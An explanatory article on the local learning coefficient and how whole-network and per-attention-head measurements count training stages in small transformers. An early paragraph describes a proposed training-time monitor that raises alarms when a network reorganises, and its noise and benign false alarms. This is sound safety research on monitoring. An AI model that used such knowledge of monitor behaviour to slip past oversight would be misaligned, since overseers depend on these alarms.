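# Counting training transitions in neural networks: whole-network and per-component measurements

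## Attention heads, loss landscapes and the local learning coefficient

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. During training, the network makes fewer errors and its internal organisation changes. Some of these internal changes happen within a short part of training, and researchers call them stages, phase changes or transitions. A transition is a change in structure or behaviour that a stated detection rule marks in a measured curve, so the number of transitions in a training run depends on the curve and the rule. One curve for the whole network gives a handful, such as five stages in one much-studied small language model. Separate curves for each part of the network can show the parts changing at different times, which may raise the count.

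Researchers want to count training transitions partly for safety. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that if abilities can form abruptly, dangerous behaviour could too. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) describes a research agenda that aims to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities, and *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an overview of the field, gives early intervention as the hoped-for benefit. One concrete form would be a monitor that measures the network at intervals during training and raises an alarm when the network reorganises, so that people can examine it before training continues. Its usefulness depends on how often harmless training sets it off. Estimation error can cause an alarm when nothing in the network has changed (a noise alarm), and so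 can a real transition that poses no danger (a benign alarm). A monitor that can detect transitions should almost certainly raise at least one benign alarm while an ordinary language model trains, because Olsson and colleagues found an abrupt early improvement in the use of earlier text to predict later text in models of every size they studied, provided the model had more than one layer.

### Loss and checkpoints

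A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100. A model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 5000, about 8.5, at every position. The training loss is the average loss over the training text. Training lowers it by repeatedly taking a small random batch of text, computing the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest), and moving all the weights a little the opposite way.

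People usually watch training through the loss curve. But the loss averages over every kind of text, so part of a network can reorganise while barely changing the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress this as a reason to measure something else alongside it.

Any such measurement needs checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at different moments of training. Researchers save dozens or hundreds during a run, compute the quantity of interest on each, and plot the results against training time. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change, and two changes that fall between the same two neighbouring checkpoints will look like one.

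The loss can be pictured as a landscape. Each setting of the weights is a point on the ground, and the loss at that setting is the height. With two weights, this is an ordinary surface with hills and hollows. With three million, it can't be drawn, but height, slope and volume still make sense. Training traces a path downhill, and each checkpoint is a point on that path. Below, $w$ stands for the full list of weights and $w^*$ for the particular point under study.

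### Layers and attention heads

The transformer is the standard design for language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which read from them and add to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes proportions over the current token and all earlier ones, which add up to one, and copies a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. A head "attends" to a token when that token's proportion is large.

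Most transformers also contain blocks that process each position on its own. Hoogland and colleagues left these blocks out of their language model because earlier researchers had already explained in some detail how small attention-only transformers work. Their model has two layers and around 3 million weights, and they trained it to predict the next token on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) individually studied the sixteen heads, eight per layer, in a model of the same kind. They label each head by layer and index, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

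Wang and colleagues sort the heads into four types.

| Type | What the head does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before the current one | In "the cat sat", attention at "sat" falls on "cat" |
| Current-token | Attends almost entirely to the current token | In "the cat sat", attention at "sat" falls on "sat" |
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it | "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" → "sat" |
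| Multigram | Helps predict a memorised common sequence, with or without gaps | "Chamber of" → "Commerce"; "prevent the leak" → "from" |

Induction takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies into each position information about the token before it, so the position of the first "sat" in the example contains information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head in the second layer matches the current token against this copied information, attends to "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. This mechanism doesn't depend on the particular tokens. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help. A multigram head, by contrast, stores particular sequences and doesn't help with others.

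Some types of head are better understood than others. Wang and colleagues identify previous-token, current-token and induction heads by where their attention goes. They call the remaining eleven of the sixteen heads "multigram" heads, because disabling one most harms predictions of common sequences. (They disable a head by replacing its output with its average output, then list the tokens whose loss rises most.) This category is broad and includes heads for dates and prices, for stock phrases from news articles, and for closing brackets. Wang and colleagues also say that they do not yet fully understand what the current-token head is for. The labels describe heads at the end of training. Several heads had different functions earlier, which is one reason to expect transitions in single heads.

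### What the local learning coefficient measures

An induction head follows a short rule, while a multigram head stores something more like a long table. A good measure of complexity should reflect that difference without requiring anyone to work out what the head does first. Counting weights doesn't distinguish the heads, since all sixteen are the same size. It also works badly for whole networks, because the count includes redundancy: in most networks, the weights can be changed in many ways that leave the function the same or nearly the same.

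The local learning coefficient, or LLC, discounts the slack. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a local version of a quantity from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of redundancy. The definition runs as follows. Take a point $w^*$ at the bottom of a hollow in the loss landscape. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and collect all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. Call the volume of this set $V(\epsilon)$. Now lower the tolerance. The set shrinks, and for very small $\epsilon$ it shrinks according to the law

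$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the constant $c$ does not affect it. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number. In the simplest cases $m = 1$, so the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

Three small landscapes show how this works, all with their lowest point at zero.

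Suppose first that the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a round bowl. The points with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whose area is $\pi\epsilon$. The area is proportional to $\epsilon^1$, so the LLC is 1.

If the loss is instead $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, the bowl is much flatter along $w_2$. The region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ has a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ along $w_1$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ along $w_2$. Its area is proportional to their product, $\epsilon^{3/4}$, so the LLC is 3/4. Making $\epsilon$ 16 times smaller reduces the area by a factor of 16 in the round bowl, but only by a factor of 8 in the flatter one.

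Finally, suppose the round bowl has a third weight $w_3$ that doesn't affect the loss. The low-loss set is then a cylinder, the same disc stretched along the $w_3$ direction. The cylinder's length doesn't change as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so its volume is still proportional to $\epsilon$. The LLC is therefore still 1, because an unused weight adds 0 to it.

When a loss is a sum of this kind, each weight with a quadratic effect adds 1/2 to the LLC, each weight with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and each idle weight adds nothing. Hoogland and colleagues therefore compare the LLC to an effective parameter count (strictly, half of one). A network with 3 million weights would have an LLC of 1.5 million if every direction were quadratic, and any redundancy lowers it. Researchers call a landscape with a lot of redundancy degenerate, so a lower LLC means a more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler solution.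 If training gave the idle weight $w_3$ a quadratic effect on the loss, the LLC would rise by 1/2, which is the basic reason to expect a change of structure to appear in an LLC curve.

Weights in a real network interact, so their separate contributions to the LLC can't simply be added. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is 1/4, well below what such a sum would give. For $w_1^2 w_2^2$, it is 1/2 with multiplicity 2, so the logarithm in the formula appears and the low-loss area near the origin shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\log(1/\epsilon)$.

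Replacing $\epsilon$ by $\epsilon/2$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so (with multiplicity 1) the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved, and more elaborate solutions need more bits. This information-theoretic reading is safer than treating the LLC as the width of the hollow, which Hoogland and colleagues warn against. A bowl with loss $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ is far narrower than the round bowl above, but its area is also proportional to $\epsilon$. Only the constant $c$ has changed, so the LLC is 1 in both.

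### Estimating it by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights at random and recording how much the loss suffers:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]$ is the average loss over random points $w$ near it, and $n$ is the number of data samples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the random points favour low loss. Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$. The estimate is small if moving from the checkpoint to these points barely raises the loss.

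The random points must be drawn with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\ell(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2)$, which favors points with low loss, while the $\gamma$ term keeps them near the checkpoint. Let $s$ be the excess loss at a random point. Since the volume below $s$ grows as $s^\lambda$, the volume of a thin shell at $s$ is proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampling weights that shell by $e^{-n\beta s}$. The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$, as the formula does, recovers the exponent $\lambda$. (This calculation ignores the pull of $\gamma$ and any logarithmic factor.) With $n\beta = 20$, random points in the round bowl have an average excess loss of 0.05, so the formula gives 1. In the flatter bowl the average is 0.0375, so it gives 3/4.

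To draw the points, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with noise and a leash. One step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice the whole procedure for one checkpoint is this:

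1. Load the saved weights $w^*$ and compute their loss.
2. Draw a small batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Move the weights slightly downhill, pull them slightly back towards $w^*$, and add a small random kick to every weight.
4. Record the loss on the batch, and go back to step 2 until the chain of steps is long enough.
5. Start again from $w^*$ several times to get independent chains.
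6. Average all the recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100. Unlike Lau, they replaced $n$ with the batch size in the multiplier $n\beta$, which amounts to sampling at a higher temperature. They also reused the same random seed at every checkpoint, so that each set of chains received the same batches and the same random noise, which smooths the resulting curve. The pull that keeps each chain near the checkpoint's weights needs some tuning. If it is too weak, a chain can move to a nearby region of lower loss, and the estimate then describes that region instead of the checkpoint.

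Measuring the full set of checkpoints took about 200 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, even though the network is tiny by current standards. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which defines the LLC by the same exponent, proposes a different measure of local volume, partly because SGLD needs so many passes over the data to converge.

Lau and colleagues checked the LLC estimate on deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network for which mathematicians have derived the true value, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The true value is not known for transformers, and the theory strictly applies only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network has seldom reached partway through training. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless got stable estimates throughout training once they constrained the random steps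 strongly enough to stay near the network's current weights, and they could then plot the LLC against training time. Wang and colleagues plot the same curve for a single head with nearly the same procedure, letting the random steps change only that head's weights.

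## How many stages a whole-network measurement finds

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the LLC curve of the whole network to divide the training of a two-layer language model into five stages. The retitled August 2025 revision keeps the same five. The model trained for 50,000 steps, with 100 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 5 billion tokens in total.

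| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

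The net rise in the LLC is about 58, and some 85% of it comes in the first 6,500 steps.

The curve shows only when each stage begins and ends. To learn what happened during the stages, Hoogland and colleagues tracked separate measures of the model's behaviour and structure, each built for a particular skill or mechanism. The best prediction from the current token alone matches the frequencies of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. The model's predictions came closest to those frequencies at step 900, the end of LM1, when their cross-entropy was only 0.3 above the lowest achievable value. Until then, zeroing the weights that encode each token's position made no noticeable difference to the loss, but after step 900 it increased the loss. The model was now learning common sequences of three and four tokens, which include ordinary words because the vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens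 ("Linux" is "L", "in", "ux").

The induction circuit, in which a previous-token head and an induction head work together, is harder to date. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads began to read from the part of each position's vector that first-layer heads write to, before any attention pattern or output had measurably changed. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token over LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began matching repeated tokens, and the model became better at predicting the 500th token of a passage relative to the 50th. The circuit therefore formed over three of the five stages, and one of those stages, LM2, also contains the first use of position and the learning of short sequences. A stage is a stretch between two plateaus and may contain several transitions or part of one.

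These boundaries are barely visible in the loss. For each doubling of training time, the loss fell on average by 0.43 in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, so its curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. The LLC rose by 7.9 per doubling in LM2, fell by 4.1 in LM3 and rose by 8.6 in LM4. Nobody has explained the fall, though Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may have to do with interaction between heads.

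### The counting rule

The LLC estimates are noisy, so a person can't simply look for the places where the curve goes flat. The procedure is this:

1. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint and plot it against training time.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the points. This is a standard statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy data, with a setting for how much smoothing to apply.
3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the step number.
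4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at a peak or a trough.
5. Mark a boundary also where the slope comes close to zero without crossing it. "Close" means below a chosen tolerance, and the point must be the flattest in its neighbourhood. Otherwise a single flat stretch would produce a whole string of boundaries.

The number of stages depends heavily on step 5. In the language model, the LLC rises in the first two stages, falls in the third, and rises in the last two. Only the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps separate a rise from a fall. At 900 and 17,000 steps the curve levels off and then keeps climbing, so those two boundaries depend on the tolerance unless the smoothed slope reaches exactly zero. If the rule accepted only changes of direction, it would give three stages for this run.

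Hoogland and colleagues say the boundaries are sensitive to the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time, and the tolerance.

Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. The model was saved every 10 steps, and most of the analysis used checkpoints 100 steps apart, which puts nine intervals inside LM1. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, LM1 would end before the first checkpoint after the start, and LM3 would fall entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints.

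Smoothing matters most for LM3, where the curve dips by only 1.57 just after climbing by almost 49. Heavier smoothing could remove the dip, and the two boundaries around it would then merge into one or disappear.

The time scale and the tolerance have to be considered together. The slope in logarithmic time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. A peak or trough has zero slope on both scales, so it stays at the same step, but the position of a levelling-off depends on the scale. A tolerance of 1 per unit of log time, for example, allows an ordinary slope of 0.0011 per step at step 900 but only 0.00006 per step at step 17,000. If the looser figure were applied throughout in ordinary time, the average slope of every stage after LM2 would fall below it. Hoogland and colleagues chose the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. This correction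 is sensible, but it is a convention that affects the count.

Once someone has fixed all four settings, the rule runs without further human judgment. The count of five is therefore reproducible, but it isn't necessarily correct.

### How firm the five is

Hoogland and colleagues also compared five training runs of the language model, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training text. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. In three of the five, LM5 was "subdivided into two additional stages", which could mean a total of either six or seven stages.

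The late subdivisions may well be noise. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains per estimate in the additional runs to save computing time, so those curves should be noisier than the original. Noise can also affect the count most in LM5, where the LLC rises by less than 2 over 33,000 steps. The slope stays near zero throughout, so a small fluctuation is enough to change its sign. The same could happen in the original run. Hoogland and colleagues say that its LM5 might be divided further, but that the estimates late in training are too noisy to draw any conclusion.

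They found no significant change in LM5 with their other measures, but they don't claim that their list of changes is complete, so this doesn't settle the matter. Wang and colleagues, however, report that the current-token head's connection to the second-layer multigram heads weakens sharply early in LM5. It is unknown whether any of the late wobbles in the whole-network curve corresponds to a change of that kind.

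The early boundaries are better supported, since they recur in every run, but their dates depend on how one estimates the LLC. Wang and colleagues estimated the language model's whole-network LLC on other kinds of text. On most of these, the curve had the same shape, shifted up or down. However, the fall in LM3 flattened out on several datasets, including one of simple children's stories, and came earlier on others, between steps 5,500 and 8,000. They attribute this mainly to having raised the estimator's multiplier $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, not to the texts. If they are right, a modest adjustment to the sampling can move a boundary by a thousand steps or turn a dip into a plateau. The estimator's settings therefore belong on the list of choices, along with the four that concern the curve.

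A change of architecture can also alter the count without altering what the model learns. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the language model. At step 900, like the two-layer model, it matched bigram frequencies most closely, began to benefit from positional information and started improving on common sequences. But in the one-layer model this was the second boundary, because the LLC had already peaked at around step 400 and then dropped until step 900. They did not look closely into why. Comparing only the number of boundaries would therefore suggest that the one-layer model had an extra early transition, even though the known changes in the two models coincide.

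Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the clear plateau at step 900 more prominent, because a larger vocabulary spreads the same text over many more pairs of tokens, making each pair rarer. The boundary at step 900 is one of the two that rely on the tolerance, so a shallower plateau might not qualify as a boundary.

### The same rule on a regression task

The second network in the study is much smaller, with about 52,000 weights. Each input is a series of up to eight examples, and each example pairs a list of four numbers $x$ with a value $y$. Within a series, $y$ is always the same weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, plus noise, but the weighting changes between series. The network has to work out the weighting from the examples and predict $y$ for the next $x$. The rule gives five stages for this network too.

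| Stage | Training steps | Change in LLC | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | The network learns to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | The same decline continues, and the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
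| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

This count is steadier, as all five runs gave the same five stages with very little variation between runs. As far as anyone knows, it is a coincidence that both networks have five. The falls in the LLC here also have a candidate explanation, unlike the fall in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that when a normalisation weight reaches zero, some of the weights after it no longer affect the output in the same way, which should lower the LLC. However, the argument strictly needs the normalisation weights to be zero, and they only get close.

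The steadier count still misses some changes in behaviour. In LR2 the LLC climbs by 149 without a plateau, while the network's behaviour changes direction more than once. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000 its outputs shrink sharply on inputs that are much larger or smaller than usual. It then recovers on the moderately unusual ones until about step 23,000. At about the same time it stops getting better at using the later examples in a series, though it keeps improving on the early ones. Hoogland and colleagues say that these measurements may reveal further substages in LR2 and LR3, none of which the plateau rule marks.

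LR5 is also too uncertain to support strong conclusions. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates with different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is more than the LLC rises during LR5. However, all five runs show the stage, and a trend across many checkpoints can be real even when it is smaller than the error in any one of them.

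### Other measures of the whole network

The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, is an older way to describe the landscape around a checkpoint. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature along all the weights. The round bowl and its copy with 100 times the curvature have different traces, 4 and 400, but the same LLC. The LLC can also distinguish the flatter bowl, $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, from a bowl in which $w_2$ is an idle weight. The Hessian at the bottom can't, because the second derivative along $w_2$ is zero in both cases.

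The Hessian $H$ of a language model with 3 million weights is too large to write out, so Wang and colleagues estimated its trace. For a random vector $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, the average of $v^{T}Hv$ equals the trace of $H$, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average. They averaged over 50 such vectors at each checkpoint. The trace curve shows the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but no break at 6,500, so it does not separate LM2 from LM3. After LM4, the trace continues to rise while the LLC mostly levels off.

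Wang and colleagues also tried two measures related to the trace. The first was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which they computed by the same method but on text generated by the model itself. Its curve had much the same shape but was noisier. The second was the rank of the Hessian, which is roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature. They had to choose an arbitrary cut-off for "appreciable", and two ways of setting it gave different curves. Neither curve showed the stages, and they call the result inconclusive.

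For the regression network, Hoogland and colleagues found that the Hessian's trace and largest curvature miss three of the four boundaries. The few steepest directions dominate both measures, whereas the LLC also responds to nearly flat ones. The Hessian curves also turn at other times, with curvature beginning to fall at about step 20,000, in the middle of LR2, while the LLC is still climbing. The network stops improving on later examples at close to the same step. Nobody has shown a connection, but the timing is a reason not to treat every disagreement with the LLC as an error of the Hessian.

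The 2024 version of the study contains another check, based only on the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the language model's outputs on a fixed set of texts throughout training, reduced them to their three main directions of variation, and traced the model's path through this space. They looked for moments when the path turned sharply or circled around a point, and accepted only those that showed up from every angle at once. They found two, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4.

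These comparisons are quite reassuring about the language model's four boundaries, because each boundary has support from a method that works differently from LLC estimation. The Hessian trace picks out the first and third, and the path of the outputs picks out the second and fourth. But neither method would have found five stages by itself, and a researcher using only one of them might have reported about three.

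Other researchers have divided the training of larger language models into phases without using the LLC. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Pythia, a family of openly released models, with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each moment of training to one of a set number of states, here five, and estimates how training passes between them. Changing the order of the training text altered how stable training was within a phase, but all the orderings shared the same map of transitions between phases. The paper also cites earlier work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that Pythia training passes through consistent phases across random seeds. These results are independent evidence that coarse phases are repeatable, but not that there are five of them, because a five-state model can identify at most five.

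### Changes too small to make a plateau

Hoogland and colleagues expect only certain "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the whole-network LLC enough to appear between separate plateaus, and they don't present their stages as a full list of what happens in training. We can therefore infer little from the count of five about how many smaller changes took place. Five isn't a strict lower bound on the number of transitions either, since at least one stage, LM5, has no identified change to go with it.

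The evidence is also retrospective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events after training was over, and that nobody has yet predicted a transition before it occurred. The counting rule also relies on hindsight, because a Gaussian process fitted to a finished curve uses points on both sides of a boundary, and a peak can't be recognised until the curve has started to fall. Someone running the same rule during training would have to wait for later checkpoints or accept boundaries that the next few measurements might erase.

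There is also no settled theory of why plateaus in the LLC should mark the ends of stages. In some very simple networks, training moves from one point where the loss is flat in every direction to another, and each stage is the period between two such points. Language models don't train like that, and their loss keeps falling through every boundary. In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the stages it finds make sense when other measures are applied to them. Their working hypothesis is that at each boundary the loss has gone flat only for some of the weights, and only on some of the data. If so, the whole-network curve indirectly reflects events in particular parts of the network.

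## Measuring one component at a time, and why the counts can differ

To study one part of a network, researchers can repeat the LLC measurement while disturbing only that part's weights. Wang and colleagues call the result a refined LLC, or rLLC. It depends on which weights researchers disturb and which text they use to compute the loss. If they disturb all the weights and use the training text, they get the ordinary LLC.

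### Definition

Divide the network's weights into two blocks. $V$ holds the weights of the chosen component, such as one attention head, and $U$ holds all the others. At a given checkpoint their values are $v^*$ and $u^*$. Choose a data distribution $q'$, which may be the training text or something else, and let $\ell'$ be the average loss on it. Now freeze $U$ at $u^*$ and measure the volume of nearby settings of $V$ that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$:

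$$\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon) = \text{volume of } \{\, v \text{ near } v^* : \ell'(u^*, v) - \ell'(u^*, v^*) < \epsilon \,\}.$$

The refined LLC describes how this volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved:

$$\lambda(w^*; V, q') = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

For a single weight with loss $v^2$ this gives 1/2, as in the ordinary LLC. "Near" means within a small neighbourhood of $v^*$. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that for the ordinary LLC a larger neighbourhood cannot give a higher value, because the value for a region is the smallest local value inside it.

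The two choices give four versions.

| Version | Weights that move | Text | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLC | All | Training text | How complex is the network? |
| Weight-refined (wrLLC) | One component | Training text | How complex is this component, given the rest of the network? |
| Data-refined (drLLC) | All | Other text | How complex is the network as far as this kind of text is concerned? |
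| Weight- and data-refined (wdrLLC) | One component | Other text | How much of this component's complexity matters for this kind of text? |

Wang and colleagues often shorten the last name to "data-refined" in their charts of single heads, although only the head's weights move.

A network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how the versions differ. Suppose half the training text is prose and half is code, the loss on prose is $u^2$, and the loss on code is $v^2$. The training loss is then $\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac12 v^2$.

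| Weights that move | Training text | Prose only | Code only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $v$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The wrLLC is 1/2 for both weights, so it doesn't distinguish them. Changing the text does, because $u$ is unused on code and $v$ is unused on prose.

Wang and colleagues also used the predictions of a separately trained one-layer transformer, instead of a collection of documents, as the comparison. At each position, they replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the one-layer model's predictions and those of the network under study. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This version measures how much of a head's complexity concerns patterns simple enough for a one-layer model to predict.

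All of these definitions require $v^*$ to be a local minimum of $\ell'(u^*, v)$. If the whole network is at a minimum of the training loss, every component is too, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, the loss $u^2 + v^2 - 3uv$ has a minimum at the origin if only one weight moves, but it falls to $-1$ when both weights move to 1. So a wrLLC can be well defined at a point where the ordinary LLC isn't. Data refinement makes the requirement harder to meet, because training doesn't minimise the loss on code alone. If the random steps reach weights whose average loss on code is below the starting loss, the estimate is negative.

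### Estimating a refined LLC

The sampling procedure is the same as for the ordinary LLC, with two changes. All the batches and recorded losses come from the chosen text, and researchers project each random step onto $V$, which discards the part that would change $U$.

The frozen weights still affect every prediction, so a head's wrLLC measures what its weights contribute to this particular network at this checkpoint.

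Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30 and the pull towards the checkpoint, $\gamma$, to 200. For each estimate, they ran four chains of 200 steps and kept every step, including the earliest. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. They estimate that the compute needed for a full set of head curves grows in proportion to the number of heads, but only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

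The pull affects what the estimates mean. Take a single weight with loss $a w^2$. The random points then have a variance of $1/(2n\beta a + \gamma)$, so the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta\, a}{2 n\beta\, a + \gamma}.$$

The exact LLC is 1/2 for any positive $a$. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the formula gives an estimate close to that in steep directions (0.48 for $a = 100$) but well below it in shallow ones (0.12 for $a = 1$), because the pull keeps the weight from moving far enough along a gentle slope.

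In practice, data refinement can therefore help detect a component that matters only for rare text, since its estimate on the full training text can be close to zero. If code made up only 1% of the training text in the two-weight example, the exact wrLLC of $v$ would still be 1/2, but its estimate would be 0.0015 on the training text and 0.12 on code alone.

Wang and colleagues don't claim that their estimates are accurate, but they think the estimates rank the heads correctly by their true values. A correct ranking is enough to compare heads, but not to add up their values.

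### Layers and other blocks

$V$ can be any set of weights, including a single attention head, two heads together, or a whole layer. Wang and colleagues measured their two induction heads both separately and as a pair. A layer's value measures something different from the values of its heads, because all eight heads can change at once and one can compensate for a change in another. Measuring a single head rules out this compensation.

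For three additional training runs, Wang and colleagues plot curves for the whole network, the embedding and unembedding weights (the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back), the attention layers together, and each layer separately. They do this for both ordinary training text and code. They also split the Hessian trace in the same way, by treating the loss as a function of the selected weights only. They don't discuss the per-layer curves, and nobody else appears to have published any, so the literature is much less useful for counting transitions by layer than by head.

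### Component values need not add up

The whole-network LLC equals the sum of its components' values in some cases but not in others. When it does, a component's curve is one part of the total. Three small landscapes illustrate both cases. In each landscape, the component values come from holding one weight at zero and varying the other.

| Loss | $u$ alone | $v$ alone | Sum | Whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
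| $u^2 + v^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first loss is the round bowl again, and its learning coefficients add up. Wang and colleagues take from Watanabe the general rule that learning coefficients add when the loss is a sum of functions that share no weights.

The loss $(u+v)^2$ breaks the rule because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If either weight is fixed at zero, the loss is the square of the other, and the LLC is 1/2. If both weights can move between $-1$ and 1, the region with loss below $\epsilon$ is a diagonal strip of area $4\sqrt{\epsilon} - \epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$ this area shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the LLC is also 1/2. Two heads that add similar information at the same position could behave like this, since the next layer receives only their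 sum.

With $u^2v^2$ the error goes the other way. If $u$ is fixed at zero, the loss is zero whatever $v$ is, so the permitted volume doesn't shrink at all and the component value is 0. When both weights move, the loss does rise. The low-loss area in the same square is

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right),$$

which is the case of multiplicity 2 mentioned earlier. The logarithm disappears from the definition only in the limit, and slowly: halving the tolerance from one millionth gives a value of about 0.44 instead of 0.5.

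For a quadratic bowl, the component measurements always sum to at least the whole-network measurement, because freezing some weights can only remove ways to compensate for changes in the others. The sum can be smaller only in a more complicated landscape, such as $u^2v^2$.

The pull in the sampling procedure makes the discrepancy smaller. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the estimates for $100(u+v)^2$ are 0.48 for each weight and 0.49 for the whole, so the sum over the weights is nearly twice the estimate for the whole. For the shallower $(u+v)^2$, the estimates are 0.12 for each weight and 0.19 for the whole, so the sum, 0.24, is much closer to the whole. For still shallower functions, the estimate becomes proportional to the Hessian trace, and the traces of separate blocks add up exactly to the trace of the whole.

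The real network doesn't seem to be in that regime. In Wang and colleagues' charts, the sixteen heads have final wrLLC values of roughly 20 to 50 each, so their sum should be more than 300. The whole-network curves in the same study stay below about 200, even though the whole network also includes the embedding weights. Wang and colleagues don't add up the values, and estimation error could distort the comparison. But the gap is large, and the sum would be expected to exceed the whole-network value if many heads can partly compensate for one another.

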